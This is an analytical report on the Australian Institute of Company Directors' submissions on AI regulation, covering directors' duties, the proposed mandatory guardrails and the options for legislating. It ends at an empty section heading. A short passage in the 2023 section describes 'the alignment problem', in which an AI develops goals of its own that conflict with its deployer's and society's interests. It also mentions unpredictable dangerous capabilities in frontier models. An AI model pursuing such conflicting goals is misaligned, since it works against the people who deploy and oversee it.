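# The Australian Institute of Company Directors' submissions on AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

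## The AICD, directors' duties and the government's AI consultations

The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) is a membership body for people who sit on the boards of companies, not-for-profits and public bodies. Since 2023 it has made written submissions to the Australian federal government on how the law should treat artificial intelligence. The two main submissions went to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The first, in July 2023, responded to a discussion paper on whether Australia's existing rules were adequate. The second, in October 2024, responded to ten proposed legal requirements, called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that build or use high-risk AI. The AICD's position developed both before and after the government decided in December 2025 not to pass a standalone AI law.

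### A body that trains directors and speaks for them

A board appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and oversees the managers who run the organisation day to day. The AICD exists to make people better at this work. It says it took its present form in 1990 through the merger of two Australian directors' associations, the older of which descended from branches of Britain's Institute of Directors. The AICD's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts its membership at 53,343. The Ethics Centre notes in *Ethics in the Boardroom* that members come from business, government and the not-for-profit sector.

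Most of the AICD's work is teaching. Its *Corporate Governance Statement* (2025) gives its charitable purpose as "advancing education in organisational governance". More than 59,000 people took part in its courses, e-learning and webinars in the year to June 2025, and more than 100,000 have completed its flagship Company Directors Course over 50 years. It now runs a short course on AI for directors with the University of Sydney. It also lobbies, and by its own count made "dozens of detailed policy submissions" in the year to June 2025, on subjects from climate reporting to aged care.

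These two roles give the AICD a mixed interest in AI law. It knows how boards work and wants them to govern new technology well. But it also represents directors, whom courts can hold personally liable, and new obligations on an organisation tend to add to what its directors must supervise. New obligations probably also bring in students, so the AICD's interests do not all point towards less regulation. Joe Longo, then chair of the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), told the AICD's annual summit that directors face an "ever-expanding thicket of risks, liabilities and obligations". He added that the law does not expect them to foresee the future, only to take considered risks under uncertainty (Longo, 2026, *It's tough being a director*).

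### Sections 180 and 181

The AICD's arguments about AI rest on two duties in the Corporations Act 2001, the main federal statute on companies.

The duty of care and diligence in section 180 requires a director to act with the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use if they held the same office, with the same responsibilities, in a company in the same circumstances. The standard is objective, so an honest director can still fall short of it. It also varies with the company. A reasonable director of a bank would ask more about a credit-scoring model than a bakery's director would about a rostering app. The section also includes a defence, the business judgment rule, which protects a director who decides in good faith and for a proper purpose, has no material personal interest in the matter, finds out as much about it as they reasonably believe is appropriate, and rationally believes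 that the decision is in the company's best interests.

Section 181 requires a director to act in good faith in the best interests of the company, and for a proper purpose. ASIC can take a director to court over either section, and the court can impose a civil penalty, order compensation and ban the director from managing companies. Directors of charities and public bodies have broadly similar duties, often under other laws.

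Suppose the board of a retail chain is deciding whether to buy an AI tool that reads job applications and rejects most of them before a person sees them. Under section 180, a careful director would want to know what data the supplier used to train the tool, whether anyone has tested it for bias against women or older applicants, who can overrule it, and how the board would learn of a problem. A director who approves the purchase without asking may breach section 180 even if she sincerely thinks the tool will help the company. If she votes for it to raise the value of her own shares in the supplier, she breaches section 181 even if the tool works well.

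Directors owe both duties to the company, not to the rejected applicants. An applicant who suspects discrimination has a claim against the company under anti-discrimination law. But the company's breach can also expose its directors to liability. In 2016 the Federal Court found that the two directors of Storm Financial, a financial advice firm, had breached section 180 by running the firm in a way that led it to break the law on suitable advice. This reasoning does not make directors liable for every breach by their company, because liability depends on whether they took reasonable care. It does explain why a body of directors would study an AI law that placed duties only on organisations and never mentioned directors.

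### The 2023 discussion paper and the government's reply

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released its discussion paper, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", on 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. The paper's aim was "to identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape", as the law firm Cornwalls reported in *Mind the Gap* (2023). The Department put 20 questions to the public. The paper left out some large subjects, including AI's effects on jobs, national security and intellectual property, according to APO, an online library of policy research. The Department (2023) invited views on voluntary tools and principles, on enforceable law, or on both. It extended the original deadline of 26 July to 4 August.

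The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted more than 500 submissions, a fifth of them from individuals. The government responded on 17 January 2024 in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). It accepted that many uses of AI need no new regulation, and reported broad agreement among submitters that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough where a system could cause harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer groups and academics more often wanted new laws or a dedicated AI Act. Submitters named at least ten bodies of existing law that might need updating or clarifying, and some asked for technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or outcomes whatever technology a company uses.

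The government's central finding was that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". Anti-discrimination law, for instance, lets a rejected job applicant complain afterwards, if she can find out what happened. A preventative (or "ex ante") rule would require someone to test the hiring tool before it was used. The government thought prevention mattered most in high-risk settings, where AI's speed and scale can make harm hard to reverse.

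The Australian Government therefore promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for those settings, to have the National AI Centre write a voluntary standard with industry, to look at voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and to set up a temporary expert group. It did not quite commit to legislation. In one passage it said it would consider what mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another whether they were appropriate.

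### The ten guardrails, mandatory and voluntary

The two main products of that promise, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and the proposals paper on mandatory guardrails, both came out on 5 September 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Australia* (2024) describes the standard as practical guidance for organisations in the AI supply chain. The Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs submission* (2024) gives the release date of the proposals paper.

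In the proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), officials took a firmer line than ministers had in January: the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. They proposed that organisations developing or deploying high-risk AI must:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, covering governance, internal capability and a strategy for complying with the rules;
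2. run a risk management process to identify and reduce risks;
3. protect AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once in use;
5. enable human control or intervention, so that oversight is meaningful;
6. tell end users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give the people whom a system affects a way to challenge its use or results;
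8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let third parties assess compliance;
10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks that demonstrate and certify compliance with the other guardrails.

An organisation would need a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market, and would have to repeat it periodically. The Department left open whether developers could assess themselves or would need an outside body or a regulator to do it. It wrote that accountability under the first guardrail "will sit at the organisational level", whatever roles individuals held. It did not propose a new personal liability for directors. It also wrote that the Corporations Act would continue to apply alongside the guardrails, so the directors' duties in sections 180 and 181 would not have changed.

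The first nine guardrails in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) closely follow the mandatory ones. The tenth asks organisations to engage with the people their systems affect, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness, instead of requiring conformity assessment. The voluntary standard is for every organisation in the AI supply chain, at any level of risk, whereas the mandatory guardrails would have bound only those dealing with high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The standard's first version concentrates on businesses that use AI, because they are the majority and had told the Department that they most needed help, and includes advice on what to put in contracts with suppliers.

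No regulator can penalise a company merely for ignoring the voluntary standard. Yet the Department worded parts of it as obligations ("You must have appropriate data governance") and said that it set expectations for what future legislation might look like. A court deciding what a reasonable director would have done about AI could well look at what the government had published as good practice, so such guidance may carry some legal weight under section 180 even though it is not law.

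### Who would have to comply, and for which uses

The Department divided responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer is an organisation or individual that designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer is one that supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, including internally. The retail chain with the hiring tool is a deployer, so it would have to follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of its own use, train the staff who oversee the tool, tell applicants about it, handle their complaints, keep records and report serious failures to the developer. The developer would test the model, document its training data and do the first conformity assessment. The Department reasoned that duties should fall on whoever has the information and control needed to manage a risk, and a retailer usually cannot inspect how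 a supplier trained its model.

However, the definition of a developer includes "adapts", so a retailer that adjusted the tool using its own hiring records might take on the heavier set of duties. The Department acknowledged this difficulty and asked how much a deployer should be able to change a model before being treated as a developer.

Whether the guardrails applied at all would depend on the use. An organisation would have to weigh six principles:

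- (a) the risk of unjustified adverse impacts on a person's rights under Australian human rights law, and on Australia's international human rights obligations;
- (b) the risk of harm to a person's safety or health, including mental health;
- (c) the risk that a system damages a person's legal position, defames them or affects them in some comparably serious way;
- (d) the risk to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
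- (e) the risk to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law;
- (f) how severe and extensive the impacts in (a) to (e) would be.

The Department gave several workplace examples. An automated service that scans CVs and decides whether a person is suitable for a job would be high-risk because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against groups. Amazon, for example, had abandoned a recruiting program that favoured men. Rostering software could also be high-risk if, for instance, it didn't account for an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance data would probably not be high-risk.

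Almost any system poses some risk under principles (a) to (e), so whether it counts as high-risk depends largely on principle (f), which requires judging how many people the system might harm, how badly and how likely the harm is. The organisation itself would make the first assessment. The European Union and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses, which are easier to apply but can catch harmless systems and miss new ones. The Department asked which approach people preferred.

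The Department treated general-purpose AI separately, defining it as a model that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes, directly or inside other systems. The model behind ChatGPT is an example. Nobody can foresee every use of such a model, so a test based on intended use does not work well, and the Department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. Developers would have to test them for dangerous capabilities and tell the government when they trained the most powerful ones. But the Department also asked whether it should instead pick out high-risk models by their technical capability, such as the amount of computation involved, or on expert advice. It did not settle what obligations an ordinary company would have if it used a general-purpose model only to draft emails, which was likely to be the more common case for most boards.

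### Three ways to legislate

The Department offered three routes for turning the guardrails into law. The hiring tool shows how they would differ in practice.

Under Option 1, the domain-specific approach, each part of government would review its own laws and add guardrails where they were missing. Rules for hiring tools might go into employment or anti-discrimination law, and rules for diagnostic software into medical device law. Businesses already know these laws and their regulators. The Department worried that the rules would arrive slowly and unevenly, with definitions that varied by sector, and that some regulators would have other priorities.

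Option 2 was framework legislation. Parliament would pass one law defining high-risk AI and the guardrails, but that law would take effect only as Parliament amended other laws to refer to it. If anti-discrimination law were one of them, the existing regulator would enforce the guardrails against the retailer, using its existing penalties. Every sector would have the same definitions, but the guardrails would apply only to those covered by the amended laws, and many of those laws do not cover developers further up the supply chain.

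Option 3 was a new AI Act that would apply across the economy and bind organisations directly. A new AI regulator, or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce it. The Department thought this the most consistent option and the best way to reach developers. But it would take time and money to set up, and could duplicate existing duties unless Parliament made exceptions for sectors whose laws already met the standard. The model for those exceptions was Canada's proposed AI legislation, which had not passed.

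The public had four weeks to respond, until 5pm on 4 October 2024, according to Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2024). The Department had allowed more than twice as long in 2023 for a far less detailed paper. It welcomed comment on anything, but did not ask in any of its 16 questions whether the guardrails should be mandatory.

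## July 2023 to May 2024: review existing law before writing new law

The AICD replied to the 2023 discussion paper on 26 July with *Safe and responsible AI Discussion Paper* (2023), a five-page letter with three main points. The government should review and update existing law before it considers any law specific to AI. It should stay broadly aligned with Australia's major trading partners, and act on evidence if the review finds gaps that need a new approach. It should also use standards and industry codes, "with appropriate oversight", alongside legislation.

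### The laws that already cover AI

The AICD's first point depends on existing law applying to AI, and it listed many laws that do. The general ones are the Copyright Act 1968, the Privacy Act 1988, the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, the Fair Work Act 2009, and the law on discrimination, cyber security, data protection, torts and contracts. Others apply to particular fields, such as financial services, government administration, surveillance and medical devices. Several would apply to the retail chain's hiring tool. Privacy law governs the personal information in the applications, anti-discrimination law governs whom the tool rejects, and the contract with the supplier may settle who pays if the tool goes wrong.

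The AICD then wrote that, under section 180, directors of companies that use AI will have to put in place appropriate arrangements to manage the risks, "including proper AI governance". It based this on a report by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney rather than a court decision. It went further on section 181, reading a company's best interests as something that can include its reputation and its stakeholders, particularly over the long term, because a damaged reputation costs shareholders money. On this reading, directors must consider how the company uses AI and whom it might hurt, such as customers, and respond, for example by setting up a governance framework.

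This argument does not fully justify the step from what directors may consider to what they must consider. Because directors owe the duty to the company, it protects other people only indirectly. If the hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants and nobody finds out, the company's reputation does not suffer, so section 181 gives its directors less reason to act.

ASIC's chair took a similar view of how far existing law reaches. In *We're not there yet*, Longo (2024) pointed to a 2022 case in which the Federal Court found that RI Advice, a financial services firm, had breached its licence obligations by failing to manage its cyber security risks adequately. He thought the same reasoning could readily be applied to AI. Those obligations were the firm's, so holding its directors liable would take the further step that the court took in the Storm Financial case. But Longo was less sure that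 existing law was enough. He gave the example of a borrower, already struggling with her bills, whose lender scores her with a biased model. The law might punish the lender without preventing the harm, and she might never learn that the lender had used AI.

### The "AI Wild West"

The AICD thought many companies did not know how much law already applied to them. Its evidence was the Human Technology Institute's *The State of AI Governance in Australia*, which Solomon and Davis published in May 2023. They found that corporate leaders generally believed Australia lacked AI-specific regulation and enforcement, and that some saw an "AI Wild West". The AICD concluded that a critical step for the government was to make developers and deployers aware of their existing obligations.

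The finding only partly supports that conclusion, because the leaders perceived both a lack of law and a lack of enforcement. Guidance can correct the first belief where it is mistaken, but it can do little about the second, particularly if it is accurate. A retailer may fail to test its software for bias because it doesn't know that anti-discrimination law applies, or because it knows and expects never to be caught. The AICD is also in the business of raising awareness, and it announced a webinar with Davis in the same letter. Raising awareness may still be the right remedy, but the AICD's interest in it is a reason to want more evidence than one report.

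The AICD also asked for further guidance on who is liable when an AI-specific risk arises, and for amendments that earlier inquiries had recommended. Its main example was a review of the Privacy Act, to which the government had not yet responded. The reviewers had proposed that organisations disclose what personal information they use in automated decisions with significant effects, and that people have a right to ask how such decisions are made. This right would help the rejected job applicant considerably, but it would not require anyone to test the tool beforehand.

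The AICD backed the OECD's AI principles and Australia's own AI ethics framework, and wanted more guidance for particular industries. It urged companies to make clear who is accountable for decisions about AI, and to govern AI together with data and cyber security. Some other groups rejected voluntary rules. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, for example, advised the government to avoid both voluntary and co-regulatory models. The AICD wanted codes to supplement law, which is easier to defend, but it did not say who would oversee them or what would happen to a company that ignored one.

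### Waiting for other countries

The AICD warned against Australia "taking an advanced position" while no overseas framework had wide support. It cited Australia's relative size, developing innovation sector and reliance on the global economy. It recommended watching the European Union's AI Act, then close to passing, and the United States' Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles.

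The economic case for this is fairly strong. The Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), a research paper from the government's independent economic adviser, describes Australia as a "regulation taker" to some extent. Australia imports much of its AI, so rules in larger markets shape the products it receives. If it imposed unusual design requirements, foreign developers might not sell there. The Commission suggested treating products that meet European standards, for example, as meeting Australian ones.

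But this reasoning applies best to rules about how models are designed. A rule that a retailer must tell applicants about its hiring tool, or let them challenge a rejection, binds the retailer, which can't easily leave Australia. The AICD's test was also hard to meet, since companies and governments still disagreed about the EU Act and a framework with "wide stakeholder support" might never arrive. Still, the AICD also said alignment would help avoid "regulatory lag", so it was not arguing that Australia should always regulate less than other countries.

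### The alignment problem

The AICD accepted that AI poses some risks that other emerging technologies do not. It named four:

- AI can present invented information as fact, often called hallucination.
- AI can keep training on new data throughout its life, which causes trouble if a company manages its data badly.
- AI trained on unrepresentative data can entrench bias through automated decisions.
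- AI might develop goals of its own that conflict with those of its deployer and with the interests of individuals or society, which the AICD called "the alignment problem".

The AICD's remedies suit the first three reasonably well. Consumer law can deal with a company whose chatbot misleads customers, privacy law with careless use of personal data, and anti-discrimination law with a biased hiring tool. A careful deployer can also test for each problem and often reduce it.

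The alignment problem is harder to treat this way. If a model acquires unwanted goals, it does so while its developer is training it, and the deployer's directors usually cannot inspect that process. They could help by restricting what the model may do and keeping a person in charge of important decisions. But most of the laws on the AICD's list apply after harm has occurred, and the companies that train the most capable models are largely outside Australia. UTS (2024) reported on a symposium where regulators were uncertain how Australian law applied to those foreign developers. The AICD named the alignment problem but left the solution mostly to others. Its remaining suggestions were to support international efforts, including the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host, and perhaps to borrow from other countries' laws later.

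The Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that researches AI safety and accountability, addressed this gap in a reply sent to the Department on the same day. It thought the Department had failed to acknowledge the risks from "frontier" models, meaning general models capable enough that they might endanger public safety (*Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper*, 2023).

The Gradient Institute separated the risks of applying AI from the risks of developing it. It largely agreed with the AICD that, for the risks of applying AI, existing law should be enforced, explained and updated where AI creates something new. It opposed the Department's idea of sorting systems into risk tiers with preset controls. A system can have a high risk of discriminating and a low risk of spreading misinformation, so a single risk level is a poor guide to which controls would work.

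The Gradient Institute argued that development was different because developers do not design a frontier model's abilities one by one. New abilities emerge, often unpredictably, as developers train models with more computing power. Some could be dangerous, such as the ability to help make chemical weapons. Developers cannot be sure of finding these before release, and a user may eventually trigger them. The institute therefore wanted developers to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must, and wanted Australia to lead the work on international standards.

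Under the Gradient Institute's plan, passing safety tests would not prove a model safe, because the plan assumes that tests can miss a dangerous ability. Regulators would therefore have to decide how much risk to accept, and the Institute did propose standards that would set that limit. Australia also has limited leverage over foreign laboratories, so the Institute wanted binding international agreements as well as national rules. These problems make its plan hard to carry out, but they do not make the AICD's plan adequate. A review of existing Australian law could show that no current law requires safety tests during training, but it could not supply the tests.

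### May 2024: a test for new law

The Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, set up a committee on the adoption of AI in March 2024, two months after the government's interim response. The AICD's *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts for Australia* (2024), dated 17 May, also covers data policy and skills, but its longest argument concerns regulation. The AICD now said that specific AI regulations might be necessary, because companies could use AI on such a large scale and because AI systems suffered from bias, hallucination and a lack of explainability. It adopted a three-step test from the Productivity Commission:

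1. Consider whether existing regulations and regulators deal adequately with the risk.
2. If they do not, consider whether clarifying or amending the regulations would close the gap.
3. If a gap remains, weigh the net benefits of new regulation, and introduce it only if they are positive.

For the hiring tool, the first step would be to look at anti-discrimination law, which already forbids the harm but relies on applicants to detect it. At the second step, Parliament might amend that law to make employers disclose and test such tools. The government would consider a new law only if this failed. It would then have to compare the tool with the human recruiters employers would otherwise use, who have biases of their own, not with a perfect recruiter. The Productivity Commission made the same point about self-driving vehicles, which it wanted judged against safe human drivers, not against a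 world with no road deaths.

The test is sensible for familiar, reversible harms but works less well for a harm that might be both new and very large. The Commission advised waiting to see what uses and harms develop, and warned against regulating "speculated harms". It also excluded artificial general intelligence from the scope of its paper. That was reasonable for a study of how businesses were taking up existing AI, but it means the AICD borrowed a test that was not designed for the most serious of its own four risks.

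### Vetting, pre-approval and general-purpose models

The AICD wanted any AI-specific law to impose heavy scrutiny on high-risk uses and leave low-risk uses relatively free. It also suggested that companies should be able to ask a regulator, voluntarily, to confirm that a planned use of AI raised no regulatory concern. The retail chain, for example, might take its hiring tool to the anti-discrimination regulator before using it. The AICD thought this would encourage companies to use AI, because decision-makers would be more confident that they had dealt with potential harms to the regulator's satisfaction. It would presumably also help directors show that they had taken the care that section 180 requires.

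The AICD didn't say whether a confirmation would bind the regulator later, affect a rejected applicant's claim, or lapse when the supplier updated the model, and much would depend on these details. Regulators would also need staff who could judge the systems. Those at the UTS symposium wanted more money and technical expertise for the work they already had. The Productivity Commission warned that regulators without such expertise may come to depend on firms for information. Such a regulator could end up approving whatever a company told it. The AICD did ask the government to make regulators' AI skills a priority.

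For the riskiest uses, the AICD went further and wrote that "pre-approval by relevant authorities may be necessary". This is a strong measure for a body wary of new regulation, and stricter than letting companies certify themselves, an option the Department later left open for its mandatory guardrails. It is also hard to reconcile with the AICD's advice, in the same paragraph, to avoid regulating "speculative or potential harmful uses", since pre-approval is meant to prevent potential harm. The AICD may have meant pre-approval only for uses whose dangers were already well known, but it gave no examples.

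The AICD was more doubtful about regulating general-purpose AI. It noted that the EU and others were seeking to regulate these systems regardless of risk, and that critics thought this would stifle innovation. It asked policymakers to consider whether such regulation was needed and whether it fitted a risk-based, technology-neutral approach. This slightly oversimplifies the EU's law, because the final Act puts heavier duties on the general-purpose models that it treats as posing systemic risk. If the Gradient Institute was right that some dangers arise in training, before anyone has chosen a use, then regulating a model by its abilities also regulates it by risk.

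### What directors said they worried about

To show the weight of existing regulation, the AICD told the committee that 30% of directors had named legal and regulatory compliance as the "number 1 issue" keeping them up at night. The AICD misreported its own survey. The *Director Sentiment Index Survey* (2024) found that 30% put compliance among their top three worries. Cyber-crime and data security came first, at 43%, and the impact of AI was at 14%. The AICD's press release, *Uncertainty weighing on Director Sentiment*, correctly put compliance second.

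The research firm Roy Morgan surveyed 1,087 AICD members who held directorships, about 2% of the membership, online in February and March 2024. Such a survey can show what those directors worry about and whether their worries change, but not whether the law is too demanding, because a rule that worries directors may still protect the public well. The 30% figure is also weak evidence about AI, because it had stayed between 26% and 32% since early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

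Only 29% of directors in the AICD survey were confident that their organisation had appropriate governance for AI, while 43% were not. This supports the argument that boards need help, but not the argument that existing duties were already producing good AI governance. Regulating AI was among the top three issues that 10% of directors wanted the government to address within three years, up from 3% in the previous survey. This suggests that some directors wanted the government to act sooner.

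### What changed in ten months

In 2023 the AICD treated AI-specific law as something the government might consider after a review. By May 2024 it was describing what such a law should contain, including possible pre-approval. It still wanted the government to explain existing law first, then look for gaps, amend the law, and pass new law only if necessary. It also continued to want Australia to align with other countries and coordinate AI rules with privacy and cyber security reform. The AICD did not set a deadline for the review in either submission or specify how large a gap would justify a new law, so a government could follow its advice for years without legislating.

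The AICD no longer included the alignment problem in its account of AI's risks. It instead mentioned that frontier systems could heighten cyber security risks, and asked for regulation flexible enough to respond.

Four days after the AICD's submission, Longo (2024), in *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, 21 May 2024*, told the same committee that directors' existing duties were technology-neutral and that the regulator, ASIC, would continue to enforce them. In November 2024 the committee went further and called for dedicated, economy-wide legislation on high-risk uses of AI, as iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported. The AICD had doubts about including general-purpose models in the list of high-risk uses, but the committee recommended doing so, according to the International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate Committee recommends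 action on AI*. The government did not respond until April 2026.

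## October 2024: qualified support for mandatory guardrails

The AICD responded to the proposals paper on 4 October 2024 in an eight-page letter. In May it had told the Senate that AI-specific regulation might be necessary. It now agreed that new regulation is needed where existing laws do not cover uses of AI that risk harming people through bias, hallucination or a lack of explainability. It also "broadly" agreed with the content of the ten guardrails and did not ask the Department to remove any of them. It did not repeat its three-step test or ask for a review of existing law first. Most of its objections concerned which organisations the guardrails would cover and whether those organisations could comply.

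### Information from overseas developers

The AICD accepted that duties should fall on whoever has the information and control to manage a risk. But it thought the guardrails assumed that deployers could readily get accurate information about how a model was designed, trained and tested. Many developers, perhaps most, are overseas, and a small Australian business has little bargaining power over them. The AICD also found it unclear how far a deployer could legally rely on a developer's assurances, and who would be liable if those assurances were wrong.

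The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already dealt with part of this objection. Guardrail 8 would require developers to tell deployers about a system's data sources, main design decisions, limitations and risks, with some protection for trade secrets. The objection therefore depends heavily on whether the guardrails would bind foreign developers, which the AICD asked the government to confirm. ASIC's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) raises the same question. Even if the law did cover foreign developers, a regulator might struggle to enforce it abroad. A deployer could then decline to use the product in a high-risk setting, which is arguably the right result for a retail chain that cannot find out whether anyone has tested its hiring tool for bias.

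The Human Technology Institute's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2024) gives more definite answers. It proposed that deployers could rely on a developer's test guarantees if they used the system as intended, but would have to run their own tests if they significantly altered it or used it for something else. The institute is not a fully independent point of comparison, since it writes guides for directors with the AICD, but their submissions differ a good deal.

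On data, the institute wanted deployers to make reasonable efforts to check that the developer had followed Australian law. It cited the Australian Federal Police's use of a facial recognition tool from Clearview AI, an American company. In 2021 the Information Commissioner found that Clearview had breached privacy law by collecting people's images without consent, and that the police had breached it too, although they had not built the tool.

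The institute also proposed a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects. A retailer could avoid liability by showing that the developer was at fault, but the rejected applicant would not have to work out whom to blame. This puts the burden of proof on the party that the AICD thought lacked information. But the retailer, unlike the applicant, chose the supplier and could negotiate the contract.

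### When a deployer becomes a developer

Because the definition of a developer included the word "adapts", the AICD feared that a deployer who made a minor change could take on a developer's heavier duties. It suggested using the test in Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which it quoted as "intentional or substantial modification". The Act's wording is "intentional and substantial", which is harder to meet. The Act defines this as a deliberate change that creates any new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination.

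The test works fairly well for the hiring tool. The retail chain would remain a deployer if it changed only the tool's colours and logo, but it would become a developer if it retrained the tool on its own hiring records, in which managers had favoured men. But Colorado's definition covers only discrimination, so a company that altered a medical chatbot in a way that made it give dangerous advice to everyone equally would still be a deployer. Australia would need a broader definition because the guardrails also cover harm to health, safety and legal rights.

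ASIC worried that companies might use the labels "developer" and "deployer" to shift accountability to one another. It suggested giving everyone in the supply chain a general duty regarding an AI system's safety. Financial services firms already follow a similar rule, under which they remain responsible for tasks they outsource. A general duty would make the boundary between developer and deployer matter less, but it would also give deployers another duty.

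### An accounting firm and the six principles

On scope, the AICD also objected that the definition of a deployer covers internal uses of AI and that the principles for identifying high-risk uses are too broad. It gave the example of a lawyer or accountant who uses generative AI when advising clients.

Suppose a small accounting firm subscribes to an off-the-shelf tool from an American developer. An accountant enters a client's circumstances, the tool drafts a letter about moving the family business into a trust, and the accountant checks and signs it. The firm is a deployer. To decide whether this use is high-risk, it would have to consider the following:

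- **(a) Human rights.** The letter is unlikely to discriminate against anyone, but the firm is giving the tool private financial information, so the right to privacy may be relevant.
- **(b) Health and safety.** There is little risk, apart from the distress that a large financial loss can cause.
- **(c) Legal and similar effects.** This is the most serious concern. Wrong advice could leave the client with a tax penalty or without control of an asset.
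- **(d) Groups.** The risk is probably small, unless the tool tends to make mistakes about, say, Indigenous land trusts.
- **(e) The economy and society.** One firm's letters cannot do much damage. Thousands of firms relying on the same faulty model might, but this firm has no way of knowing what the others use.
- **(f) Severity and extent.** The firm has few clients and a qualified person checks each letter, which lowers the risk. If the accountant merely skims the drafts, it is considerably higher.

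The use is probably not high-risk if the checking is genuine, but another careful firm could reach a different answer, so the AICD's complaint about uncertainty is reasonable. The AICD also asked whether one principle was enough to make a use high-risk, and whether likelihood counted under (f). The Department had largely answered both questions when it explained that organisations should consider the principles as a whole, and that likelihood and safeguards are relevant to (f). The AICD had a stronger case for wanting (f) itself to mention likelihood.

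Despite these problems, the AICD preferred principles to a list of high-risk uses, because a list can catch harmless systems and become outdated. The Law Society of NSW's *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) also favours principles for their flexibility, but the think tank Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) calls for a specific list. ASIC saw advantages in principles but thought the proposed ones were unclear, and worried that they could miss dangerous uses as well as catch harmless ones. It could not tell whether they would cover credit scoring, poor advice about retirement savings, or trading algorithms that learn to manipulate prices. It also doubted that individual organisations could always judge the shared risks that arise under (e).

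The Human Technology Institute suggested combining the approaches. Use in a sensitive field such as health care would count towards a high-risk rating but not determine it, so software that managed a hospital's stationery could still be low-risk. The organisation would also weigh the system's benefits. This might well produce better decisions than either a list or the Department's principles, but the decisions might not be easier to predict because there would be more factors to weigh.

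The AICD disagreed most directly with other bodies about human rights. It said that an organisation would need legal advice to apply the seven international treaties and six optional protocols to which Australia is a party, and it cautioned against incorporating them wholesale. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for High-risk AI* insists on an express reference to both domestic and international human rights law. The Human Technology Institute thought that using the definition of human rights in a 2011 federal Act could provide certainty. But that definition refers to the same seven treaties, so an organisation would still need guidance on what they mean for its own case.

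To show what was at stake with internal uses, the AICD cited an industry estimate that AI could add up to $115 billion to the economy, with 70% coming from internal processes. The estimate gives little indication of what the guardrails would cost, because they would apply to only some of those processes. Internal uses, such as the retailer's hiring tool, can also be dangerous.

### Exclusions from Europe and Colorado

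The AICD proposed narrowing the definition of high-risk AI by using the exceptions in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act. These exclude systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The Department had already suggested that a similar mechanism might suit Australia.

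The firm would have a good claim to the second exclusion if the accountant wrote the letter and used the tool to improve its style. The claim would be weaker if the tool wrote the first draft, which is the use the AICD was trying to protect. The firm might call the draft preparatory, but it would already contain the advice, and a busy accountant may not change much.

Article 6(3) is also an exception to the EU's list of high-risk uses, which does not include ordinary accounting advice. It exempts some systems within the listed uses. The AICD wanted the exception without the list, which is possible, but the exclusions would then have to cover more systems. The AICD did not mention that the EU always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals. Without that limit, the supplier of a hiring tool might argue that ranking applicants only prepared for a manager's decision.

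The AICD's alternative was Colorado's rule, which covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". Consequential decisions are limited to matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The accounting firm would probably fall outside the rule because it is advising its client, who makes the decision. The hiring tool would be covered even if a manager approved each rejection, because a substantial factor includes an AI recommendation that serves as a basis for the decision. Of the two models, Colorado's seems closer to what the AICD wanted.

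When the AICD recommended the Colorado law and the EU's high-risk rules, neither had taken effect, so nobody knew how courts would interpret them. In August 2025 Colorado postponed the start of its law from February to June 2026. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

### "Best efforts"

The AICD wanted at least initial relief from guardrails that depended on immature technology or on other companies. Its model was a "best efforts" standard in guardrail 6. An organisation would use the reasonable information available to it "without undue cost or effort", a phrase also used in international climate reporting standards.

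The Department had proposed a best-efforts standard only for making AI-generated content detectable, because watermarks and labels were still unreliable. It had not applied the standard to telling people that AI was involved in a decision about them. The AICD wanted to extend the standard to any guardrail with a high degree of uncertainty or dependence on third parties, which could include much of what a deployer does.

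ASIC warned against this sort of relief where other laws are stricter. For instance, the ban on false or misleading statements about financial services has no exception for a company that tried its best to comply. The Human Technology Institute preferred a duty to take "reasonable steps", which Australian courts already know from workplace safety and other areas of law.

The two standards could lead to different results. If the accounting firm asked the developer for test results and received only a brochure, it might argue under the AICD's wording that it had used all the information it could get at a fair price. Under a reasonable-steps test, a court could ask whether a reasonable firm would have used the tool at all. The AICD's version includes the word "reasonable", so the gap may be smaller in practice, but it still makes it easier for a firm to defend itself by saying it didn't know.

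### Vetting by a regulator

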